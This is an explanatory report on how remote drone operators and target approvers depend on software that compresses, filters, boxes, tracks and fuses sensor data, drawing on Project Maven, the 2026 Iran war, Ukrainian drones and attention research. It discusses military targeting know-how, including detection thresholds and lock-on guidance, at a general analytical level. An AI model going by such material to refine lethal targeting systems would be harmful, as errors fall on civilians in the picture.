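# Remote weapon operators' dependence on machine-processed sensor feeds and target cues

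## What does a remote operator see, and what has software done to it first?

A remote operator is a person who controls or authorises the weapon of an uncrewed vehicle from a distance and sees the target only through a display. Examples include the crew flying a large armed drone by satellite from another continent, a soldier steering a small explosive drone through video goggles, and an officer who approves targets at a workstation but does no flying. Armed forces have fought this way since the early 2000s. For most of that time, the picture on the screen stayed fairly close to what the camera recorded, but this has become less true since about 2017. Software now searches the video for vehicles and people, draws boxes around them, combines the video with radar and intercepted messages, and ranks the results.

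Governments that use such systems usually defend them by saying that a human makes the final decision. That human decides from a picture, so the strength of this defence depends on how the picture is made.

### One vehicle, from sensor to trigger

One night in 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the overhead surveillance was aimed at the compound, and no human observer had noticed a vehicle heading south about three hundred metres away. Drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that detection software from the Pentagon's Project Maven picked out the vehicle, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicle. According to the survivor, it was carrying three farm workers home, two of whom died. The US military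 rejected his claim of harm.

The helicopter crews were on the scene, but they were sent there because of a detection produced by the kind of processing that also generates a remote operator's video. This processing has several steps, most of them common to all airborne video, and each step removes something from the picture or adds something to it.

A camera covers one patch of ground at a time. Zooming in gives more detail on a vehicle but pushes the road behind it out of the frame. At night the sensor is usually infrared and records heat, so an engine shows up bright while colour, lettering and most differences in clothing disappear. Operators train with these limits, but they still can't know what was just outside the frame.

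Next the video has to fit through a radio link. Uncompressed high-definition colour video at 30 frames a second is about 1.5 billion bits a second (1,920 × 1,080 pixels × 24 bits × 30). If the link carries 5 million bits a second, the encoder must discard about 299 of every 300 bits. It sends a complete frame only occasionally, sends the changes in between, and coarsens fine texture. Small, faint, fast-moving things lose the most detail, and a distant person carrying something is often all three. The operator can tell when compression goes badly wrong, because the picture freezes or breaks into blocks, but normally can't distinguish a patch of ground that the encoder smoothed from one that really was smooth. Distance also adds delay. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite takes about a quarter of a second to go up and come down, so a crew that moves the camera waits at least half a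 second to see the result, plus any processing time.

Aircraft shake, so software stabilises the video. It works out how the ground shifted from one frame to the next, then moves and turns each frame to cancel the shift. This trims the edges of the picture and fills new pixel positions with averages of the measured ones, which is harmless for most purposes. Some enhancement alters the image much more. A neural network trained on sharp photographs can make a blurred shape crisp, but the added detail comes partly from those photographs. Unless the display marks the difference, the operator cannot tell an edge the sensor measured from one the network added.

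Next, automatic target recognition software detects objects in the sensor data and assigns them to classes such as "truck" or "armed person". It gives each candidate a box, a class and a score, and the display shows only the candidates that score above a set threshold. In Barisha, the software flagged a vehicle that people had missed. When the software misses an object, the error is harder to catch, because a candidate below the threshold gets no box and the display gives no sign that it was detected. The object may still be visible in the video, but an operator would have to be looking at that part of the picture to notice it.

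A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame so that each vehicle keeps one identity as it moves. When a vehicle passes behind a building, the tracker can keep moving the box by predicting the vehicle's speed and direction. If two vehicles pass close together, the identity can jump from one to the other. An operator who watches the whole time may notice the jump, but one who looks away for ten seconds can miss it and return to a normal-looking box around the wrong vehicle.

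The vehicle may also turn up in other data, such as a radar return, a phone signal, or a line in an intelligence report. Sensor fusion combines several sensors or reports into one estimate of what is where. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform of this kind, draws on more than 150 data sources, according to Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*. Fusion helps because a radar can confirm what a cloud hides from a camera, but the combined estimate tends to leave out how old the sources are and where they disagree. A map symbol built on this morning's video can look exactly like one built on a database entry from years ago. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) notes that out-of-date intelligence reportedly led to the strike on an Iranian school on the first day of the 2026 war.

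The fused result reaches the operator as a target cue, which is a software-generated mark, box, label, arrow or alert that shows where a possible target is or what it is. Some cues depend on rules that users write. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a data-integration product from the US company Palantir, in which vision models detect and track objects and language software processes text feeds. Palantir claims that the product can automatically notify users whenever the data meet conditions they have set. Such an alert shows the operator that a rule was triggered, but the operator has to look further to find out which data triggered it.

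The last step is approval, which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated on Maven in a talk at a Palantir event. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* carries the transcript, and Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* quotes the same passage. Stanley said the user turns a detection into a candidate for attack with a "left click, right click, left click". The software then works out which available aircraft or other weapon best suits the target, the user selects an option, and the order goes out from the same screen. By then, the shape in the video has become a workflow entry with a proposed weapon. The person approving it can read the entry, but it is much harder for them to tell whether anyone earlier in the process checked it against the video.

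### Names for the alterations and the errors

Software can do four things to a picture.

- *Selection* is choosing what the display shows. Example: the software detects forty vehicles and puts the twelve with the highest scores on the screen.
- *Annotation* is adding marks. Example: a red box labelled "armed person" appears around a man with a spade.
- *Reconstruction* is re-creating missing detail. Example: a network sharpens an unreadable number plate into readable characters.
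- *Fabrication* is showing what no sensor ever recorded. Example: a truck appears in the video of an empty road.

Annotation is the easiest to undo, since the original pixels are still there and the operator can switch the box off and look. Selection is everywhere, since even a zoom lens does it, and it leaves no visible gap. The line between reconstruction and fabrication is blurry. If the software keeps moving a box after its target passes behind a building, the box's position is a reasonable inference for two seconds but close to an invention after a minute. Fabrication can also be unintentional. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that current AI errors often come out as plausible but false outputs. A text summary that mentions a weapon found in none of the reports is one such fabrication.

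Most of the named human errors involve a decision-support system, software that analyses data and recommends a judgement or action that a person may accept or reject. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, where the person acts on a wrong output (firing at the man with the spade because of the label), from errors of omission, where the person fails to act because no alert came (overlooking the gunman with no box around him). Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's output when following it would have been right, as when a crew dismisses a correct "ambulance" label because the software got one wrong last week.

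Refusal is an operator's decision not to carry out or authorise a strike that someone has ordered or a system has recommended. A pilot who holds fire because a child has walked into the frame is refusing. A rubber stamp is an approval that a person would have given whether or not the recommendation was right. From the outside it looks the same as a considered approval, and both would appear in a log file as the same click.

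### A Reaper crew and a small-drone pilot

How well an operator can check what software has done to the feed depends on the job. The crew of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large US surveillance and attack drone, is the best placed of the three compared here. The *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, lists the Reaper among the aircraft used against Iran. A pilot flies the drone and a sensor operator works the camera. They can switch from infrared to daylight video, zoom out, circle round to the other side of a building, or wait. For them, raw video means the live feed before anyone draws on it, though it has already been compressed. They may watch a house for days before a planned strike, but have only minutes when troops under fire call for help.

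Other people watch too, including intelligence analysts at other sites, a controller on the ground, a commander and sometimes a lawyer. They are less of a safeguard than their number suggests, because they are mostly watching the same feed. If compression has removed a child from the image, nobody watching that feed can see the child. People also miss things without software. Stanley's reason for putting software on drone video was that people who stare at a screen for sixteen hours get tired and distracted, and miss things.

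The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine works with far less, wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's nose camera. Jamming can cut the radio link, and so can the ground once the drone drops low on its final approach, when steering matters most. Such a drone can cost as little as $400, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief written during the Iran war, and Ukrainian officials credited drones of all types with more than 80 per cent of enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025.

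Lock-on guidance lets a drone keep steering toward its target if the link to the pilot fails. The pilot places a marker on the target while the picture is still good. Software on the drone stores the patch of image under the marker, searches each new frame for the best match, and steers to keep that match in the centre. Wood and colleagues call this kind of function "last mile targeting" in weapons that have only limited autonomy or that lose their connection to a human operator.

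The pilot therefore decides early and on old information. At 25 metres a second, the last 500 metres take twenty seconds. In that time a civilian can step out of a doorway, or the tracker can shift from a vehicle to the shed beside it. If the link has gone, the pilot sees neither and cannot call the drone back. The goggles show only static, and there are no raw data to check. The pilot can refuse the strike up to the lock and, if the picture holds, for some moments after it.

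The small-drone pilot can, however, be better off than the Reaper crew in one respect. A second drone often circles above, and its crew and the command post watch the approach through its camera. The lock-on software does not process that video, so it is a modest example of an independent channel, a source of information about the target that does not pass through the software being checked.

It is clearer that lock-on guidance is used in the war than how common it has become. The Cipher Brief reports that autonomy is mainly for terminal guidance, navigation through jamming and collision avoidance, that full autonomy remains rare, and that most systems keep an operator in control or supervising. It does not give the share or number of drones with terminal guidance. The move toward more distant operators and greater autonomy is clearer, because Ukrainian drone pilots are themselves targets.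 One brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its operators in a single week. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov wants operators to control drones from anywhere in the country, and wants full autonomy after that.

Ukraine also has people who approve targets but don't fly drones. Its Avengers software searches drone and camera feeds and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every fifty seconds around the clock. Officials describe the software as a filter and say humans validate its output. The Cipher Brief asks at what point exhausted staff are only rubber-stamping. The answer depends partly on how many people share the work, which the weekly figure doesn't show.

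### The Maven workstation

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 as a tool for drone video. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the problem was that analysts had to search footage frame by frame for objects that might appear for only a moment. Maven's algorithms were trained first on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia and reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson's book as Shabibi relays it. Google, the original AI contractor, let the contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and Palantir took over its role.

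According to Stanley, the models could find cars and people, but the army wasn't set up to use the detections. In an exercise with the 18th Airborne Corps, detections arrived in an operations centre that ran on whiteboards and PowerPoint. The team concluded that the workflow was the bottleneck and built software for all of it. The Maven Smart System now puts on one screen what used to take eight or nine separate systems, between which staff moved detections by hand. It shows a map, detects objects, manages the list of targets, proposes which weapon should attack which target, and sifts and summarises intelligence reports. Users can also ask it questions in ordinary language, a feature that has relied on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on the model's use and gave contractors six months to stop working with the company.

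Kahn and colleagues report that the 18th Airborne Corps, with twenty people using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than two thousand. That is a large saving in staff, but it also means that about 1,980 fewer people handle the material before a decision, any of whom might have said that something looked odd. Nobody knows how many mistakes those people caught or added, and the comparison of speed doesn't measure this.

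Maven has grown quickly since then. A first contract in May 2024 was worth $480 million over five years, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*). On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it its own line in the defence budget. A Pentagon official said that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by 22 September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all of its units, including reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

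The war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 and drove much of this. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, Manson reports. The official count passed 11,000 on 28 March, in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026), and 13,000 on 6 April, the 38th day. (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the 13,000 at the one-month mark, about a week early.) Peak daily use of Maven's language models rose 4,425 per cent, to around 20 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Token use indicates how much the models read and summarised. Neither it nor the fact sheets, which count targets struck however they were found, show how many targets the software found first.

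Official statements about AI's role have been consistent. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a CENTCOM spokesman, told Manson that the tools do the initial screening of incoming data and generate "points of interest" that analysts then verify, and that the tools make no targeting decisions. His commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in a March video that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as reported in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). The Washington Post's unnamed sources described a more active system, according to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). They said that in the planning phase Maven with Claude generated hundreds of possible targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

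Both accounts can be true, because a person can make every final decision from a list that software compiled and ranked. A War on the Rocks commentary on AI in targeting calls this a "triage trap", in which the workflow determines which options a commander sees. This is selection in the sense used above, and it happens before the human in the loop sees any options.

A user at this workstation can switch types of data on and off, which is an advantage over a fixed picture. But Marines, for example, get accounts only in the domains they are authorised to access, so a user may see a symbol without permission to open the report behind it. More people are formally involved here than in either of the other positions, and Hawkins describes a rigorous legal process that includes commanders and leaders. However, they work from the same fused picture, so an error in the fusing reaches all of them.

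The least reliable figures are those for time per target. War on the Rocks divides a day by a thousand strikes to get about 86 seconds per targeting decision, which assumes that one person handled every target in sequence, starting on the morning of the war. In fact, planners had prepared many of the targets beforehand, and many teams worked in parallel. Over the full 38 days, the same calculation gives about one target every four minutes. A more useful figure, from General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in LatestLY, is that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, meaning they emerged in real time. Those targets can't have had weeks of preparation, but it is not public how many people worked on each one or for how many minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the window for reviewing the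 intelligence was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow, but he gave no number.

Software can reduce the approval step further. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports, from conversations with the company, that parts of its platform can run so that a person approves the target and the software connects everything from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information on a phone or tablet. In another example from the company, the software sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot need only confirm by releasing the missile. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a platform that shares a picture and gives humans possible targets to review is fundamentally different from one that does the targeting itself. Maven started as the first kind of platform, but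 its new status could let it become the second.

### What an approval is worth

An operator's approval is evidence to an outsider about the target only if the operator would have refused a bad one. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that software nominates 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. If the operator approves all 100, the review changes nothing and 10 per cent of the strikes are wrong. If the operator approves the 90 good targets and refuses five of the bad ones, those refusals reduce the share of wrong strikes to 5 in 95, or about 5 per cent.

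An operator can catch a bad target nomination only if it looks different from the good ones somewhere on the screen. Sometimes it does, as when the box says "truck" and the video plainly shows a tractor. But when the same error has shaped the box, the coordinates, the written summary and the ranking, the wrong target looks as well supported as the right ones, and a careful operator may approve it just as a careless one would. As far as anyone can tell, when officials promise a human in the loop, they are describing a real person who does decide. But if software has shaped what that person sees, their approval may not be good evidence that the target is correct.

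## How do detection thresholds and sensor fusion decide what reaches the screen?

Much of what software does to an operator's picture is ordinary arithmetic. An operator who knew the numbers could work out how far to trust a given box, but the box doesn't show them.

### From scores to boxes

A modern detector is a neural network trained on images in which people have boxed and labeled objects. Given a new image, it proposes many candidate boxes and computes a raw number for each class it was trained to recognize, such as car or pedestrian. A fixed formula converts each raw number into a score between 0 and 1. Many detectors then remove duplicates by keeping only the highest-scoring box among those that overlap heavily. The software then applies the threshold and displays only the remaining boxes whose scores pass it.

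Qi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are*, point out that a detector's raw score is not a probability. Its meaning depends on the size of the object, so a score of 0.8 can stand for different odds that the label is right on a large truck and a distant one. To get probabilities, they ran a detector on labelled images, grouped the detections by score and size, and measured how often each group was right. These probabilities are reliable only as long as new images resemble the labelled ones.

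If a detector's scores are real probabilities, the threshold follows from a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the person setting it thinks that leaving a hostile object unmarked is ten times as bad as boxing a harmless one. The system should then box a candidate with probability *p* of being hostile whenever 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11 (about 9 per cent). At that setting, the system is working as intended when it draws a box that has a 10 per cent chance of being right. The operator receives this military and moral judgement as a software setting.

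Four quantities describe the result. The *detection rate*, usually called recall in research papers, is the share of hostile objects that get a box. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless objects that get one. *Precision* is the share of boxes that mark hostile objects. The *base rate* is the share of all objects in view that are hostile, and it depends on the place rather than on the software.

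In an example with invented numbers, a drone's camera passes over 10,000 objects, of which 100 are hostile, and the same detector runs at two settings.

| | Loose threshold (90% detection, 5% false alarms) | Strict threshold (70% detection, 0.5% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile objects with a box | 90 | 70 |
| Harmless objects with a box | 495 | about 50 |
| Boxes on the screen | 585 | about 120 |
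| Precision | 15% | 59% |
| Hostile objects with no box | 10 | 30 |

A developer could truthfully advertise the loose setting as having 90 per cent detection and only 5 per cent false alarms, yet about 85 of every 100 boxes would be wrong. Harmless objects outnumber hostile ones 99 to 1, so even a small share of them produces more boxes than the real targets do.

Precision also changes when the drone moves to an area with a different share of hostile objects. Over a battlefield where one object in ten is hostile, the loose setting puts 1,350 boxes on the screen, and two-thirds of them are correct. Over a quiet town with ten hostile objects in 10,000, the same software at the same setting shows about 509 boxes, of which nine are correct. A precision figure from one area is therefore a poor guide to precision in another unless the base rates are similar.

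Whoever sets the detection threshold decides whether the operator gets more false boxes or more unmarked hostile objects. At the loose setting, the operator has to sort through many false boxes. At the strict setting, the screen looks clean, but 30 hostile objects go unmarked. The system can log each false box that an operator rejects, and the unit can count these rejections at the end of the day. A hostile object with no box leaves no such entry, so the unit learns about it only if it turns up some other way. Feedback from the field is therefore likely to push thresholds upward, even where that makes things worse.

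A strict threshold can also leave unmarked the things that would give an operator reason not to fire. If the software marks civilians, for example, it will miss some of them, so the absence of boxes is weak evidence that a street is empty.

Thresholds can even determine which parts of the picture leave the aircraft. When the radio link has little bandwidth, some systems send only the regions where an onboard detector has found something, and the receiver fills the rest with plain grey. Qi and colleagues tested this on 1,610 images from VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs of Chinese cities and suburbs. More than a third of the labelled objects in them are tiny, covering less area than a 16-by-16-pixel square. At a standard threshold of 0.25, the system lost 41.5 per cent of the tiny objects because it had not sent most of the ground they stood on. Lowering the threshold to 0.02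 saved some of them, but used more bandwidth and lost more objects to compression.

Qi and colleagues' method weighs the expected number of correct detections in a region against the bytes needed to send it. To match the accuracy of a well-tuned threshold, it needs 42.4 per cent fewer bits for tiny objects but 25.4 per cent more for objects of all sizes, because it drops large regions first when bandwidth is scarce. The test used civilian still photographs, so it shows how the technique behaves but is not evidence that any armed drone uses it. Under this scheme, if the software fails to box an object, the operator may see only grey in its place.

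### How a label travels

The tracker links boxes from frame to frame by predicting where each object it already follows will be in the next frame. It pairs the object with the new box that best matches the prediction, then corrects the prediction. The object keeps its label through each pairing. If the detector called a man an "armed person" at 14:02, he is still labeled an "armed person" at 14:10 unless some rule in the tracker changes the label.

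Some trackers combine the class scores from many frames, which helps with brief misreadings but not persistent ones. Suppose each frame makes "armed" twice as likely relative to "unarmed". Starting from even odds, ten independent frames would raise the odds to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. But at 30 frames a second, ten frames span a third of a second and contain almost the same pixels. If a man's spade looks like a rifle in one of them, it will probably look like a rifle in the other nine, so the correct odds are nearer 2 to 1. *Distributed Consistent Multi-Robot Semantic Localization and Mapping* (2020), a robotics paper, shows algebraically that using one measurement twice raises the probability of the leading class. Later frames may not correct the mistake, because once the man has put the spade down or turned his back, the video carries little evidence either way and the tracker keeps the label.

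A tracker may also keep an object marked on weaker evidence than it needed to mark it in the first place. *Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision* (2026) notes that many trackers discard low-scoring boxes, but ByteTrack uses nearly all of them. It uses the weak ones to continue existing tracks. This is sensible because a truck may score lower when a tree partly hides it, but it also means that a wrong box can stay on the screen with scores too low to have put it there.

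The pairing step can also move an identity from one vehicle to another when they pass close together. When they are closer than the tracker's usual prediction error, both ways of pairing detections with tracks fit about equally well, but the software must still pick one. If it picks wrong, the second vehicle gets the first vehicle's label and any history an analyst has attached to it.

Objects can get mixed up when sensors share labels. *Enhanced Multi-Target Tracking in Dynamic Environments* (2024) describes networks in which each sensor labels a new object with the time of first detection plus a running number. Sensors that detect different new objects at the same moment can give them the same label, and information about one object may then be attached to another. Adding the sensor's identity to the label fixes this. One object can also end up with several labels, so a single truck can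 appear on the map as two.

### When two reports are really one

Fusion software has to calculate how much a new report should change an existing estimate. The odds that an object is hostile after the report equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the report would be if the object were hostile than if it were harmless.

With the base rate from the earlier example, the odds that an object is hostile start at 1 to 99. A video report that is ten times as likely if the object is hostile as if it is not raises them to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 per cent. If an intelligence summary of the same strength follows and has a separate source, the odds become 100 to 99, or about 50 per cent.

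But if the person who wrote the summary was only restating the video report, the correct multiplier is how much more likely the summary is if the object is hostile than if it is not, given that the video report already exists. A restatement is equally likely either way, so the multiplier is 1 and the probability stays at about 9 per cent. Software that treats the two reports as independent will show 50 per cent, and one more restatement will raise that to 91 per cent, although nobody has looked at the object again.

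Real cases often lie between these extremes. If the writer of the summary also had a weak source that doubled the odds, the correct odds are 20 to 99, a probability of about 17 per cent.

Engineers have known about this problem for decades. They call it double counting, rumour propagation or "data incest", a term that *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) takes from work on sensor networks. *State Estimation* (2026) works through an extreme case in which two systems pass a single estimate back and forth, each treating what it receives as new information. Their stated uncertainty shrinks towards zero even though the only measurement was made at the start.

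Sources can overlap without being copies. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists several causes, including a shared map and one data stream that already contains another's measurements. Two drones whose video goes through the same detector share that detector's weaknesses. Under the standard formula for averaging equally good measurements, if the errors of any two have correlation *r*, then *n* measurements are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that number above 2.

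One remedy is exact fusion, which has to record where every piece of information came from so that the software can remove whatever two estimates have in common, as *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains. When that record is missing, a method called covariance intersection can combine estimates without assuming that they are independent. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes the method as treating them as maximally correlated. The result is less precise than exact fusion would give.

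These methods suit positions and speeds better than claims about who someone is or what a building is used for. Engineers can test a position estimate within seconds by checking whether new measurements fall as close to the prediction as the stated uncertainty implies. They have no similar measurement to test the claim that a house is a command post, and if a strike destroys the house, the claim may never be tested.

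A fused symbol can hide double counting as well as the age of its sources, because a sound score of 50 per cent and an inflated one produce the same mark. If the system sends an alert above 40 per cent, double counting can trigger an alert for an object whose correct score is below that threshold. Opening the list of sources may not help, because a video report and an intelligence summary would also be listed as two different sources if they really did corroborate each other. The operator would have to find out who wrote the summary and what that person had read.

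Operators can also feed the system's own output back into it as new evidence. Suppose a crew looks at the symbol, finds nothing in the blurry video to contradict it, and records "visually confirmed". Unless the system also records that the symbol prompted the check, the next user may treat that entry as a third source.

### How accurate are detectors from the air?

Public studies mostly report average precision, or AP. The tester lowers the threshold step by step, notes the precision at each detection rate, and averages the results, so that a perfect detector scores 100. To count as correct, a box must overlap the true outline by at least 50 per cent in the lenient version, while the strict version averages scores over requirements from 50 to 95 per cent. An AP of 27 does not mean that 27 per cent of the boxes are right. Scores from different datasets aren't comparable, but a fall within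 one study is informative.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested public detectors on military targets. The team, from European research institutes and defence companies, used 3,316 video frames showing people, civilian cars and armoured vehicles such as T-72 tanks. The frames had never been public, so no detector could have trained on them. In aerial footage, the best detector reached an average precision of 27.1 out of 100 on the lenient measure, and none passed 10 on the strict measure for small objects. Some of the low scores matter little in practice, because the software found a tank but left its gun barrel outside the box, and so failed the overlap test. But none of the detectors had been trained on military images, and the paper concludes that such training is still crucial.

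Unfamiliar surroundings are a large part of the difficulty. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a vehicle detector on three sets of infrared drone images. It scored 63.3 on new images from the same sets, 50.8 on an unseen set with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on an unseen set filmed from much lower altitudes. Adding real infrared images from that last set to the training data raised the score to 52.3, so the low score came largely from a lack of similar training images.

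In *LiG-DETR*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) sorted VisDrone images by weather and light and trained only on cloudy scenes. Their own detector, the best on average, fell from 34.8 on cloudy images to 26.7 in fog and 22.0 at night. YOLOv13-L, a widely used type, fell from 31.9 to 13.5 at night and to 18.4 in sunshine, which bad weather can't explain. Each group contains different scenes, so some of each drop may come from the locations. In a separate test on ordinary VisDrone images, Zhang and colleagues' detector scored 64.4 on cars but only 34.9 on pedestrians and 20.2 on bicycles. This gap may matter more than the average to an operator looking for bystanders.

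Poor video harms detection at least as much. Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional-Degradation UAV Image Restoration*, added artificial rain, haze, blur, noise and compression faults to drone images in 43 combinations, then ran a small detector on them. Averaged over all 43, the detection rate fell from 55 to 10 per cent and precision from 59 to 15 per cent. Restoration software raised them only to 26 and 35 per cent. Compression alone can also reduce accuracy. At a low data rate, Qi and colleagues measured a fall in AP for tiny objects from 8.72 to 4.58. The loss varies by object class. In a remote driving test, *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) reports that bicycles became nearly undetectable in low-quality video.

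A threshold that works in one setting can also fail in another. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) covers flying drones rather than targets on the ground. It reports that on one test set, 3 per cent of detections were false when the detector was trained on matching images, compared with 76 per cent when it was trained on other data.

Other results are much better. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), a team that includes US Army researchers, tested nine pairings of detector and training set on computer-generated images of vehicles from directly overhead. The lenient APs ranged from 81 to 94. All nine pairings were weak on urban scenes, and seven were weak on industrial scenes. Adding a few thousand real images of the weak scene types raised the overall score by up to 13 points. More training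 data also helps in general. A detector trained on the very large collection described in *LEVIRDet* (2026) scored 54.6 on an outside benchmark, against 37.0 for the best competitor.

None of these figures measures the accuracy of Maven or any other fielded system. Wood and colleagues note that many details of military systems are classified or only partly public. Armed forces can train detectors on their own footage and use better cameras, so their detectors may perform considerably better than public ones. But they also face opponents who hide, use civilian vehicles and try to deceive sensors, and these tests do not include such conditions.

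The benchmarks also test an easier task than the operator's. They measure whether software can find a vehicle or a person, but not whether it can tell if that person is hostile. Liezenga and colleagues had to merge tanks and family cars into one "vehicle" class, and they say that a human operator would have to judge the threat. The studies of ground targets score single images, so they leave out tracking and fusion errors. Their images are also crowded, with an average of 47 labelled objects in each VisDrone test image. A surveillance drone may spend hours over an almost empty road, where false boxes make up a larger share of what appears on screen.

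An outsider can't tell from average precision how likely a box on a military display is to mark a real target. That would require the detection and false-alarm rates at the threshold in use, for that terrain and weather, and the base rate of real targets on the ground.

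## How do target cues change what operators notice?

A box around a hostile vehicle changes where the operator looks. People find a marked object much faster than an unmarked one, but while they attend to it they are more likely to miss other things nearby. Psychologists call this attentional tunnelling, and it can cause errors of omission even when the software is right about everything it marked. An operator who fires on a correctly marked truck and never notices the child beside it may have missed the child partly because the box drew attention to the truck.

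Most of the experiments used head-worn displays that draw arrows or boxes over the wearer's view. These displays are closer to a small-drone pilot's goggles than to a Reaper crew's monitors, but users of all three search a scene while software marks part of it.

### A nuclear device beside a tank

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested eight civilians at the University of Illinois and eight Army personnel in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory. Each participant wore glasses that simulated a helmet display and played a scout looking for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain projected on the walls of a small room. When they found a target, they pressed a button, said whether a tank or soldier was friend or foe, and gave the target's compass bearing.

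The display cued every tank and half of the mines but no soldiers, and the cues were always right. Each cue was an arrow that pointed towards the target and changed into a lock-on mark once the target came into view.

On one trial in ten, the terrain also contained a nuclear device, within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. It never had a cue, but it stood out from the background more than the other targets did, and under the instructions, reporting it took precedence over everything else.

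| Target | Did it have a cue? | How often participants found it |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | Yes | Nearly always |
| Soldier | No | Nearly always |
| Land mine | On half the trials | No significant difference with or without a cue |
| Nuclear device beside a soldier | No cue on either | 72% |
| Nuclear device beside a tank | Cue on the tank only | 53% |

The mines give the clearest measure of a cue's benefit because they appeared both with and without one. Cues made the search much faster but didn't significantly change how many mines people found. They also made participants more likely to miss the most important object in the scene. Participants missed it 47 per cent of the time when it appeared beside a cued tank, compared with 28 per cent when it appeared beside an uncued soldier.

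Even with no arrow to distract them, people who knew the device mattered most overlooked it 28 per cent of the time. Yeh and colleagues attributed this to expectation, because the device was rare, while tanks, soldiers and mines each appeared on about a third of the trials.

The extra 19 points can't all be attributed to the arrow. A tank looks different from a soldier and might have drawn more attention even without a cue. The procedure may also have contributed, because participants could report only one object per trial and the display then went dark. The arrow led them to the tank quickly, so some may have ended the trial before they came across the device. An operator who stops searching after finding the target has the same problem, but a crew that keeps watching the area has another chance to notice what it missed.

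### Cues that are sometimes wrong

A later experiment addresses part of this doubt by varying the cues' reliability. In *Display signaling in augmented reality*, Yeh and Wickens (2001) had 16 military personnel pilot a simulated uncrewed aircraft and search for camouflaged targets. Some targets had cues, which were right either every time or 75 per cent of the time. Cues again helped people find expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller with the less reliable cues. Reliability should have made no difference if the cued objects drew attention only by their appearance.

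As target recognition software improves, operators find more of the targets it marks, but they may also miss more of those it leaves unmarked. A developer who measures only how quickly operators find marked targets will see steady improvement and won't detect any increase in missed unmarked targets. Making the software less accurate would not solve this, since at 75 per cent accuracy one cue in four is misleading.

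Yeh and Wickens also showed the terrain at two levels of realism. The more realistic scenes increased people's reliance on the cues when the cues were reliable. It would be easy to conclude that a lifelike picture makes people trust the system behind it, but the other accounts of this research point elsewhere. Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, report that realism did not directly influence trust in the display. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, her doctoral dissertation, attributes the effects of realism to the targets being harder to see in the more detailed scenes. So people seem to have leaned on the arrow because they could see less for themselves, without coming to think better of it. (The three accounts share so much of their design that they probably describe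 the same experiment, and they should count as one finding.)

If that explanation is right, the effect of a better picture depends on whether the extra detail makes targets easier to pick out. A sharper camera that separates a truck from the trees around it should make an operator less dependent on the box, but a detailed three-dimensional map full of rocks and shadows could increase that dependence, even though the map looks more realistic.

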